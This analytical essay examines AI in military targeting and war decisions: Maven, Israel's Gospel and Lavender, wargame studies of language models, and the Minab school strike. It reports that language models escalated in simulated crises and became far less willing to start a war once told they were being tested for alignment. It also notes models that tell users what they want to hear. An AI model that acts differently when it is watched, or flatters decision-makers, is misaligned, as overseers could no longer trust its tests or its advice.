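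Commanders gained authority but lost staff who could tell them what a strike might do to civilians. About 200 staff had worked on reducing civilian harm, and former personnel told ProPublica that around 90% of that effort is gone. Before a war, these staff would have mapped where civilians lived and updated the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the Pentagon restored a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. Critics of the programme had argued that law and procedure already protect civilians and that more oversight would make commanders hesitate.

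Hegseth also dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". The dismissals may discourage officers from objecting to a strike.

### Faster targeting and a larger opening attack

The size of an opening attack depends partly on how many targets staff found, studied and validated before the war. The United States used decision-support software to speed up this work in the war with Iran, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how cadets and the public respond to machine advice. Claude reportedly helped with 1,000 attacks on the first day. Israel's Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, is the best-known example of software that generates large numbers of targets.

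Preparing targets faster changes what generals can offer a president. If staff can prepare only a hundred targets in the time available, the president can choose between a limited strike and a campaign that grows over weeks, with chances to negotiate or stop along the way. If staff can prepare a thousand, generals can also offer a single massive attack intended to end the war at once. Leaders who dislike long wars may find that option hard to refuse, but if they choose it, hundreds of strikes will have taken place before they can learn anything from the first.

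This is an inference about incentives, and there is no public evidence that AI led Trump to choose war. RUSI credits the opening strikes mostly to years of American and Israeli intelligence work. But its account shows that good targeting information can influence when a war begins. The CIA had reportedly located Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, shortly before the attack, and that was decisive in the choice to strike immediately.

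A larger opening attack also makes the limits that leaders set beforehand more important. A limit on expected deaths per strike that seemed cautious at 20 strikes a day permits fifty times as many deaths a day at 1,000. Leaders who expect that pace could also cap total expected deaths, or require a pause for review after a fixed number of strikes.

### Language models in simulated crises

AI advice can also influence the decision to fight. Researchers have had language models play governments in simulated crises to learn whether that advice leans towards escalation.

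In an early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one language model at a time control eight invented nations for 14 turns (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). Each nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination. They gave each action a score of −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence or 60 for a nuclear attack.

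All five models escalated early, and none significantly de-escalated over the course of a game. Of the four models with safety training, GPT-3.5 escalated most. In the scenario that began peacefully, its average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and 0.2% of its actions were nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack, but 7% of the actions taken by a version of GPT-4 without safety training were nuclear attacks.

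A higher average score doesn't necessarily mean that a model was more violent. GPT-4 scored 9.8 in the peaceful scenario without any violence, while Llama 2 scored only 4.4 despite occasional nuclear attacks, partly because GPT-4 took about three times as many actions. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and the models they tested are long out of date.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three GPT models played the same game separately. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. Among the newer models, GPT-4 matched the experts on only ten actions and GPT-4o on only nine.

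The models were sometimes more restrained than the experts. All three were more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. The two newer models were also more likely to recommend using an AI-enabled weapon to pick targets. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o recommended holding fire less often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which put the lives of American personnel first and avoiding escalation third. The models were poor at imitating people in other ways too. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what a simulated team did.

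*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used stronger models and a much longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

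At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the program raised an already severe choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

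Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a time limit. The median of its highest escalation levels was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in those with a deadline, on a scale that ends at 1,000. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time. Still, if the result holds up, a staff officer who tells a model that the president must decide within the hour may change what it recommends.

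Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got less alarming results in a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and one never did. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

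Part of the gap between under 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first figure counts single decisions and the second counts whole games, which contained about 31 decisions on average. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one use. The rest of the gap may come from the set-up. Payne's models faced an opponent who hit back, in a game that somebody had to win, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for only one choice.

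### What the games can tell us about governments

These experiments are useful for comparing models and showing what changes their answers, but they are much weaker as forecasts of what a government would do with the same advice. Real leaders can consult allies, send private messages, ask for more information or simply wait, and the games left out many of those choices. When Jensen and colleagues let models answer "none of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 19% of the crisis questions, usually to combine options or attach conditions. None of the experiments gave a model's advice to a leader facing a real decision, so none measured whether the advice would change that decision.

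*The Prompt War* (2025) points out another drawback of long games. So much happens over many turns that researchers cannot isolate what drove a model's decision. They can avoid this problem by asking the model about a single decision and changing one fact at a time.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given high or low values for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average was 20.7. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing. The models mostly gave less weight to the chance of success and domestic support, and there was no clear evidence that they gave more weight to civilian deaths.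 A buyer who relies on an obvious safety test could therefore get a model that is more willing to start a war in use than it was in the test.

### Better analysis and ignored warnings

AI may make leaders more cautious. Rivera and colleagues list the usual arguments, including that software can take in more information than people can and may be less swayed by emotion. A good system might find the one report that undermines a war plan, or show a president how often similar plans have failed. The experiments don't rule this out, since models often recommended restraint and an average willingness of 20.7 out of 100 is low.

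But a warning has to reach someone who will act on it. In February 2026 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, reportedly told Trump that an attack could shatter Iran's forces quickly and might bring down its government. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* describes how, according to press reports, Trump's advisers responded. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, called regime change "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed it with a profanity. Vice President JD Vance doubted that escalation was wise. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained the risks but made no recommendation. The CIA had also judged that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard might replace Khamenei if he died. Trump attacked anyway. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, but his government was still in power when RUSI published its commentary during a later ceasefire.

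Both commentaries rely on leaks, and officials who leak tend to remember their own advice as correct. Just Security rejects the more charitable reading, that Trump made a reasonable choice between competing views, because most of his senior officials had dismissed regime change so bluntly. On that evidence, the advisers had the information and were willing to object, but they had no power to refuse.

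The same intelligence agencies were extremely influential when they could say where Khamenei was. Trump used the intelligence that helped him attack and discarded the intelligence that weighed against attacking. If other leaders do the same, AI that improves both kinds of intelligence will make attacks more effective but won't improve decisions about whether to attack.

A language model may even be easier to overrule than a CIA director. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such systems may produce the answers users want to hear. A leader who dislikes the first answer can also ask again. Jensen and colleagues put each crisis question to a model five times, and for 24% of the questions the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

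Congress could at least make ignored warnings easier to find. American law requires the president to notify Congress when forces enter hostilities, but it does not reliably give Congress a record of what the intelligence agencies thought beforehand. Just Security proposes that Congress get one, including the gaps in the evidence, any dissent and the assumptions behind the plan. A president could still go to war against advice, but if he later said that nobody had expected Iran to close the strait, the intelligence committees could check his claim against the record.

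## Finding and ranking targets

Once leaders have set limits on force, analysts look for targets within those limits. To nominate a truck as a target, an analyst has to judge that a shape in a picture is a truck, that it is military, that a second report concerns the same truck, and that it matters enough to justify a target file. Software now makes many of these judgements before anyone reviews the result.

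### How analysts found targets

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American analysts searched drone video frame by frame. There were never enough of them, and some drones filmed around the clock with nobody watching. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, as saying that people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. They moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems and sometimes worked from printouts.

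Israeli intelligence officers used a slow procedure called incrimination to nominate a person as a target. An officer cross-checked the evidence that a man was a senior member of Hamas, found his home and contact details, and then established when he was at home. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), officers could do this for each person while the list held only a few dozen names.

Finding targets by hand was slow, which limited how many people and buildings a military could attack and meant that someone had usually looked at the evidence for each one. But manual analysis also missed things when nobody watched the video, such as a family in the courtyard or a missile launcher behind the house.

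### What the software does

The first step is detection, in which a computer-vision model trained on labelled images searches video or satellite pictures and draws a box around each likely target that scores above a confidence threshold. An analyst used to judge whether anything in the picture deserved attention, but a reviewer who checks only the boxes never sees the objects that scored below the threshold.

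A detector can correctly find a vehicle without establishing whether the people inside are a threat. One night in 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven's software picked out a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander had to judge in the middle of the raid whether its occupants were a threat, and called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, retells the account of a survivor named Barakat, who said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The Pentagon rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

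The software then combines reports from different sources. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, imagines a radar that records a vehicle at 45 mph while a camera records 38 mph. The software has to determine whether that is one vehicle or two, and which reading to trust. The reviewer sees a single mark on a map, without the conflicting readings. The reviewer also can't easily tell whether the mark rests on two independent kinds of intelligence, as the American rule for Yemen and Somalia once required, or on one mistaken report copied into several databases.

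When the target is a person, software may also score how closely that person resembles known fighters. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes such a program. The program's clues include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The model determines how much each clue counts. A reviewer who sees only the score cannot check whether the clues have an innocent explanation. In a war they often do, because people lose phones and flee their homes.

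In filtering, somebody sets a threshold score, and everyone above it goes on a list of candidates. The threshold sets how much doubt is tolerable for the whole population at once, a judgement that officers once made case by case. If the threshold has been lowered since the day before, the reviewer may not know that a name on the list would have been absent then.

Software can also rank what remains. Maven ranks the aircraft and weapons available for a strike, and users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Whoever chose the ranking criteria has judged how much speed matters compared with everything else, and an option that would do less damage to nearby houses may rank low.

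Finally, the software presents the result. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines for friendly forces and no-strike zones. Language models can summarise thousands of detections or answer questions about them, so their output determines which facts a reviewer reads first and how any doubt is worded. A building without a blue outline is ambiguous. Somebody may have checked it and found nothing to protect, or it may be a clinic that nobody entered in the database.

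The AI Now Institute, an American research group, and Airwars trace AI through six stages of an attack in a joint visual project. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argued in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries chain together different algorithms, each with its own flaws, and that these flaws feed into one another. If four operations in a row each get 95% of cases right, and their errors are independent, 81% of cases come through without a mistake. The figure could be higher if later steps catch earlier errors, or lower if bad data from one step makes the next less accurate. Khlaaf's account helps locate where errors enter, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

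### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts that Google, the original contractor, declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees protested. Palantir took over. The Maven Smart System is the project's main software platform. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object, compares the weapons available nearby, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. The system also helps staff plan operations and share intelligence with allies. Claude powered its language-model functions before the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's products.

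The number of Maven users doubled during the war with Iran, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They struck more than 1,000 on the first day, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven.

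These totals are not due to the software alone. Strikes also need aircraft and missiles, and staff had surely prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. The totals also don't show how many strikes hit the wrong thing. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

The best-known claim about Maven is that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using it matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history. The claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The smaller cell belonged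 to the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had refined Maven through Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets.

That comparison is between exercises and a war. In the exercises, soldiers fired at practice targets, and the software's developers were on hand to help. The claim also concerns efficiency, and Probasco gives no corresponding rate of wrong nominations. If the reduction in staff carries over to combat, nearly 2,000 fewer people will handle the evidence. Many of them did clerical work that won't be missed, but some could have noticed that a location looked wrong.

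Army leaders want Maven to help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A commander working alone would have 3.6 seconds per decision. Twenty people dividing the work, without checking one another's decisions, would each have 72 seconds per decision. Maven can supply enough candidate targets for this pace, since the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then managed part of the project, has said that it can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour.

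Published accuracy figures for Maven are few and old. In December 2017, a few days into its first trials in the Middle East, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building in video from a small drone about 60% of the time. Just over a week into the trials, after several updates, the figure was about 80%, according to a Defense One report on the blog Deep Blue Horizon (2017). In early 2024 Bloomberg published a comparison from the 18th Airborne Corps, in which the corps's soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven did so about 60% of the time, or less than 30% in snow.

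Maven could still have found more tanks than an analyst in 2024. If those figures are the share of tanks that each would find in the footage they examine, an analyst who recognises 84% but has time for only a tenth of the video would find about 8% of all the tanks. Software that recognises 60% and searches all the video would find 60%, but it would also raise many false alarms, which somebody must then reject. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since 2024, but the Pentagon has released no comparable figure for the war with Iran.

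People can also correct the software when they have time to watch it work. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. Their exercise cycle brought new software every 90 days.

There is little evidence on whether Maven protects civilians. Shabibi examined Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose, but Maven may not be the cause. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, and the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used Maven.

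### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's two best-known targeting systems are the Gospel, which recommends buildings, and Lavender, which marks people. Most of what is publicly known about how officers used them comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Their reporting relies mainly on anonymous intelligence officers.

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, described the Gospel, an AI system the Israeli military uses to generate targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said that staff once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a system using AI produced 100 a day. Israel reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or nearly 430 a day. Officers said that in earlier wars, when the air force attacked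 100 to 200 targets a day, it had run out of targets with military value. One member of the unit that generated targets said staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and felt judged by how many they produced.

Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. Six intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that, about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Commanders then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer, identified as B., spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man. A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home.

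That check could not catch the errors B. considered most common. When a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, the software kept tracking the phone, and the new owner was usually also male. Lavender also marked police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant. One source said that Lavender's training data had included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives, so people who communicated like those workers were more likely to get a high score.

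Officers also lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets. B. described superiors shouting for more. Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought it had been a serious decision to take at his level. Human judgement had moved to relatively junior officers, who could expose more than a thousand people to attack with a single change.

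The limits on civilian deaths were also loose. Two sources said commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, where previously they had allowed none. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and then rose again. For some senior militant commanders, the limit exceeded 100. Fixed limits saved time, as the American ceilings did.

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected much of this in a reply to the Guardian. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to independently verify every target and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of every strike. It also denied approving strikes by category.

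The Israeli military's denial that it uses any predictive system is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that learns the features of known Hamas members, rates other Palestinians by their resemblance to them and applies a threshold. He said it had helped find missile squad commanders in 2021. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The military's denial about human checks is harder to assess, because its reply mostly describes what the directives require while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate.

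The officers' testimony also has weaknesses. One of them said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, yet others said that free use of Lavender's lists began about two weeks into the war. But the main claims fit other reporting. An NZ Herald article based on interviews with more than a dozen people also found that Israel had greatly increased the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and some people familiar with Israel's practices thought automation had made the change possible. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that hurried reviews, if the reports are right, probably had several causes, including trust in the machine, pressure for numbers and fatigue. Commanders could have reduced the pressure and fatigue without changing any software.

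### Why an accurate classifier can produce a bad list

The share of fighters in a population, known as the base rate, strongly affects how many names on a list are wrong. Suppose that 2% of 1,000,000 adults are fighters, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 9,800 | 27,800 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 970,200 | 972,200 |
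| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier labels 98.8% of the population correctly, but 9,800 of the 27,800 people on its list, or 35%, are civilians. Civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among civilians puts many of them on the list.

Lowering the threshold makes the list longer but less accurate. Suppose the classifier now catches 95% of fighters but wrongly flags 3% of others. The list gains 1,000 fighters and 19,600 civilians, and 61% of the people on it are now civilians. An officer who asks for more names on a quiet day may not realize that the mix has changed so much.

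Lavender's reported 90% comes from a sample that staff took of people the software had already marked. It therefore estimates the share of the list that was marked correctly, and needs no further adjustment for the base rate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. With a sample of 300, chance alone would make the estimate uncertain by only three or four percentage points either way.

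The 90% rate is much less certain at other thresholds. The longest list had 37,000 names, and 90% of that is 33,300, more than the roughly 30,000 members Israel believed Hamas had in Gaza. Lavender also marked members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which may account for the difference. If it does not, either Israel's estimate was too low or the longest list was less than 90% accurate. The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser standard than being a fighter whom forces may lawfully attack, and it could not show who would be carrying the phone on the night of the strike.

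One officer said he trusted the statistical approach more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He had a point, since grief and anger distort judgement and a score does not vary with the reader's mood. But commanders knew to expect thousands of wrong names from this approach, and the check they kept could not find most of them.

### Davidovic's argument about AI agents

In the systems above, people fix the steps and thresholds in advance. An agent based on a language model breaks a goal into steps itself, carries them out with tools such as databases or drones, checks the results and tries again. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents that help with tasks from planning campaigns to executing the "kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to striking it. Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that when such agents combine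 intelligence and help to find targets, they make human judgement ineffectual.

Her first reason is that agents take over initiative. Ordinary software prompts a person at points its designers chose, while an agent can decide when to do so. It might recall that shade from trees made a certain vehicle look a different colour last time, and so accept a lower confidence level or send another drone without consulting anyone. Even if its code contains a rule about when to consult an operator, a language model may have to interpret that rule.

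Agents also take over interpretation. If a commander says that a hostage is probably in one of several trucks and asks which one, the agent works out what counts as evidence and which sensors to rely on. If the order is broader, such as to keep control of the air over a sector, the agent sets its own intermediate goals and reorders them as conditions change. Because it also stores information about earlier events, it can respond differently to two situations that look identical to its operator.

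Davidovic's modest test for human judgement is that it must help explain why forces struck one target and not another. The main explanation is usually the commander's broad aim and the evidence about each target. If an AI agent interprets the aim and selects the evidence, the judgement of the officer who approves the strike explains very little of the outcome. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left his alibi out of the file.

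Davidovic considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement when they design and test an agent. She replies that their intentions are too remote once the agent has revised its plans and drawn on new memories. The second is that people could monitor the agent while it works. She takes this more seriously, but thinks the steps would be too many and too fast to follow without another AI system. The human monitors would then be judging whether the software was behaving properly rather than whether a building is a barracks. The third is that a person may still make the last decision, which she answers with the example of the prosecutor.

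Armed forces and their supporters rely heavily on this last objection. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre said in his lecture that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour because users can validate the AI's labels. But users may not have time to validate them, and some intelligence may now reach commanders without that check. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews.

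Davidovic's analogy, however, supports a narrower conclusion than hers. The police officer who leaves out the alibi is a person, and prosecutors have always depended on what the police choose to tell them. Legal systems address this by requiring disclosure and letting the defence bring its own evidence. Similarly, a reviewer who can order a new drone picture, or ask an analyst who has read the raw intelligence, may discover what the agent left out and reject the target. The reviewer's decision would then be the main reason the building was not destroyed. Her conclusion holds when the reviewer has only the agent's selection to go on, which would be nearly every case at 1,000 recommendations an hour.

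She also acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a language-model agent at the core of her main example, Anduril's Lattice command system. Maven has offered users assistants built on language models, but it is unclear how much these can do on their own. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, though, much simpler software can have the same effect. B. spent 20 seconds checking each target whose score passed a threshold, and felt that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

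Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic. She would prefer governments to stop treating a final human signature as their main safeguard, test the agents together with the people who use them, and keep some controls that do not depend on the language model's interpretation. For example, ordinary code could block any nomination within a set distance of a school until a person had examined it. The agent could not bypass that rule by reinterpreting it, but the rule would fail if the school was missing from the database.

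## Checking a target before it is approved

Target validation follows nomination and is usually the last time anyone re-examines the evidence, because the commander who approves the strike tends to work from a summary.

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike on the school at Minab, describes this duty as binding custom, so it applies to the United States as well. The law sets no procedure for validation, so each military chooses its own checks, and the American ones are the best documented.

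| Check | Who makes it | Status in American practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the site is for, and how old the evidence is | Target developers at the regional command | Required |
| Vetting of the intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Optional |
| Search of the no-strike list | Target developers | Required |
| Collateral damage estimate | Specially trained targeting staff | Required for planned strikes |
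| Choice of weapon and time | Weapon planners | Required, as a precaution in attack |
| Legal advice | Military lawyers | Standard for planned strikes |
| Civilian-harm review | Civilian-harm specialists | Optional, but routine in recent years |

### Confirming what a building is

Every site in the American target database has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report. Target developers read the entry, study pictures and other intelligence, and record what the site contributes to the enemy's military effort. They also have to check the dates, because whether a building is a lawful target depends on how the enemy uses it now, and a ten-year-old photograph establishes very little about that. The New York Times (2026) reports that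 when the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, officers should update it with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

Staff also search the no-strike list for the target and its neighbours. The search is quick, but it finds only what somebody has entered.

Vetting tests whether a target's description is accurate, while a validation board checks the target as described. The doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 calls vetting an "optional process", according to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. A target can therefore pass validation, which is compulsory, even if its description is false.

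Just Security interprets the published doctrine more strictly, as requiring targeting officers to review current intelligence from every source rather than simply accept a label inherited from a database. That duty exists, but the organised outside review that would enforce it happens only if the commander asks for it. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign.

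### Estimating the harm and choosing the weapon

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs set out the American method for estimating collateral damage in an instruction numbered 3160.01. The published version has five levels, and staff stop at the first one where the risk to civilians is low:

1. Staff confirm the target, mark its boundary and look for civilian buildings close enough for a large weapon to damage.
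2. If there are any, staff work out whether a guided or unguided weapon could hit something of the target's size without endangering them.
3. They pick a particular weapon and redraw the danger area around the point it will hit.
4. They try to shrink that area with a smaller warhead, another angle of attack, or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is inside the building.
5. If civilian buildings are still in the danger area, staff estimate how many people the strike will kill or injure, and the commander may have to refer the decision upwards.

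At the fifth level, staff estimate the casualties in each civilian building by multiplying the floor area at risk by a standard density of people, and then by the share of those people they expect the weapon to harm. In an invented example, 600 square metres of a school lie in the danger area, the density during lessons is 20 people per 100 square metres, and staff expect a quarter of those people to be casualties. The estimate is 120 × 0.25, or 30 casualties. At night the density and the estimate are both zero, so changing the hour of the attack can protect more people than changing the weapon.

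This method counts people in and around buildings that staff know to be civilian. If the target is a school that the database lists as a naval building, staff draw the danger area around it and look for civilians next door. They have no reason to count the children inside or to avoid school hours.

### What a military lawyer can catch

Military lawyers, known in the United States as judge advocates, work with targeting staff at each level of command. They advise whether a target is a military objective, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether planners have taken feasible precautions. The commander makes the decision, but a lawyer's objection can strongly influence it. In 2001, a lawyer's objection prevented a strike on Mullah Omar.

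A lawyer can catch an argument that fails even if its facts are true, such as a claim that a bakery is a target because soldiers sometimes eat there. A false fact is much harder to catch. Under the First Additional Protocol, a school or other normally civilian building is presumed not to be in military use if there is doubt. But a lawyer who reads "naval facility" in the file may not realise there is any doubt. Just Security concludes that legal review based on the outdated label would not have exposed the error at Minab.

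In such a case, the lawyer's most useful question is how old the latest picture is. The duty to verify gives the lawyer good grounds to ask it and to withhold approval until someone answers.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Iranian state media give a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

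The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what follows comes from anonymous officials. Some of them work for organisations that may share the blame, so they have reason to stress other people's mistakes. But their accounts agree on most of the sequence of events. They also show which of the five conditions for an effective check failed at each step: information, time, authority, willingness to refuse, and a refusal that changes what happens.

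The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times established from satellite images that between 2013 and 2016 workers fenced it off, removed the watchtowers near it and opened three public entrances. The walls separating it from the base were complete by 2017. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website for years, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

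At least one American, an intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran in 2019, noticed the changes and noted them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, and the remark never reached commanders. The analyst had the information and was willing to report it, but the report changed nothing, so the fifth condition failed. As a result, the first condition failed for everyone who later relied on the database.

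The Los Angeles Times reports that staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years and that none of them updated the entry. It is unclear whether they missed the school, and so lacked the information they needed, or saw it and left the correction to somebody else. Anyone who saw it either lacked the authority to change the entry or didn't use it.

### Why the entry stayed wrong

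Official targeting data still comes from MIDB, a database that dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. The Government Accountability Office described its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated system, MARS, but that work is years behind schedule.

The same database holds the national target lists and the no-strike lists, which exposes both to common-cause failure. If an agency has never recorded a building's conversion into a school, for example, both lists will probably be wrong, and checking one against the other is unlikely to reveal the mistake. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told the Associated Press that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date.

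Either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for updating the Minab entry. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required analysts to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years, but that they fell far behind. Analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. He also said that analysts routinely warned their superiors and that the agency's leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable.

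If he is right, the second condition had gone unmet for years before the war, because the agency had too few people for the number of entries. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, says targeting declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

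The shortage was worse for this site because the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea rather than on Iran's naval forces. In the last days of February, the Revolutionary Guard's navy was suddenly near the top of Central Command's list. The site became a target for the first day of attacks, although no one had maintained its entry while it was a low priority.

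### The last days of February

The Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening attack to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Officials close to the inquiry told Bloomberg that this order left less time to finalise targets. Their account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

Analysts could not refresh every entry before the attack. According to Aydogan's (2026) summary of CNN's reporting, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, they began with mobile and more dangerous targets and left many fixed sites unverified. This order made sense for finding targets, because missile launchers move, but it was poor for protecting civilians, because a fixed building can be turned into a school.

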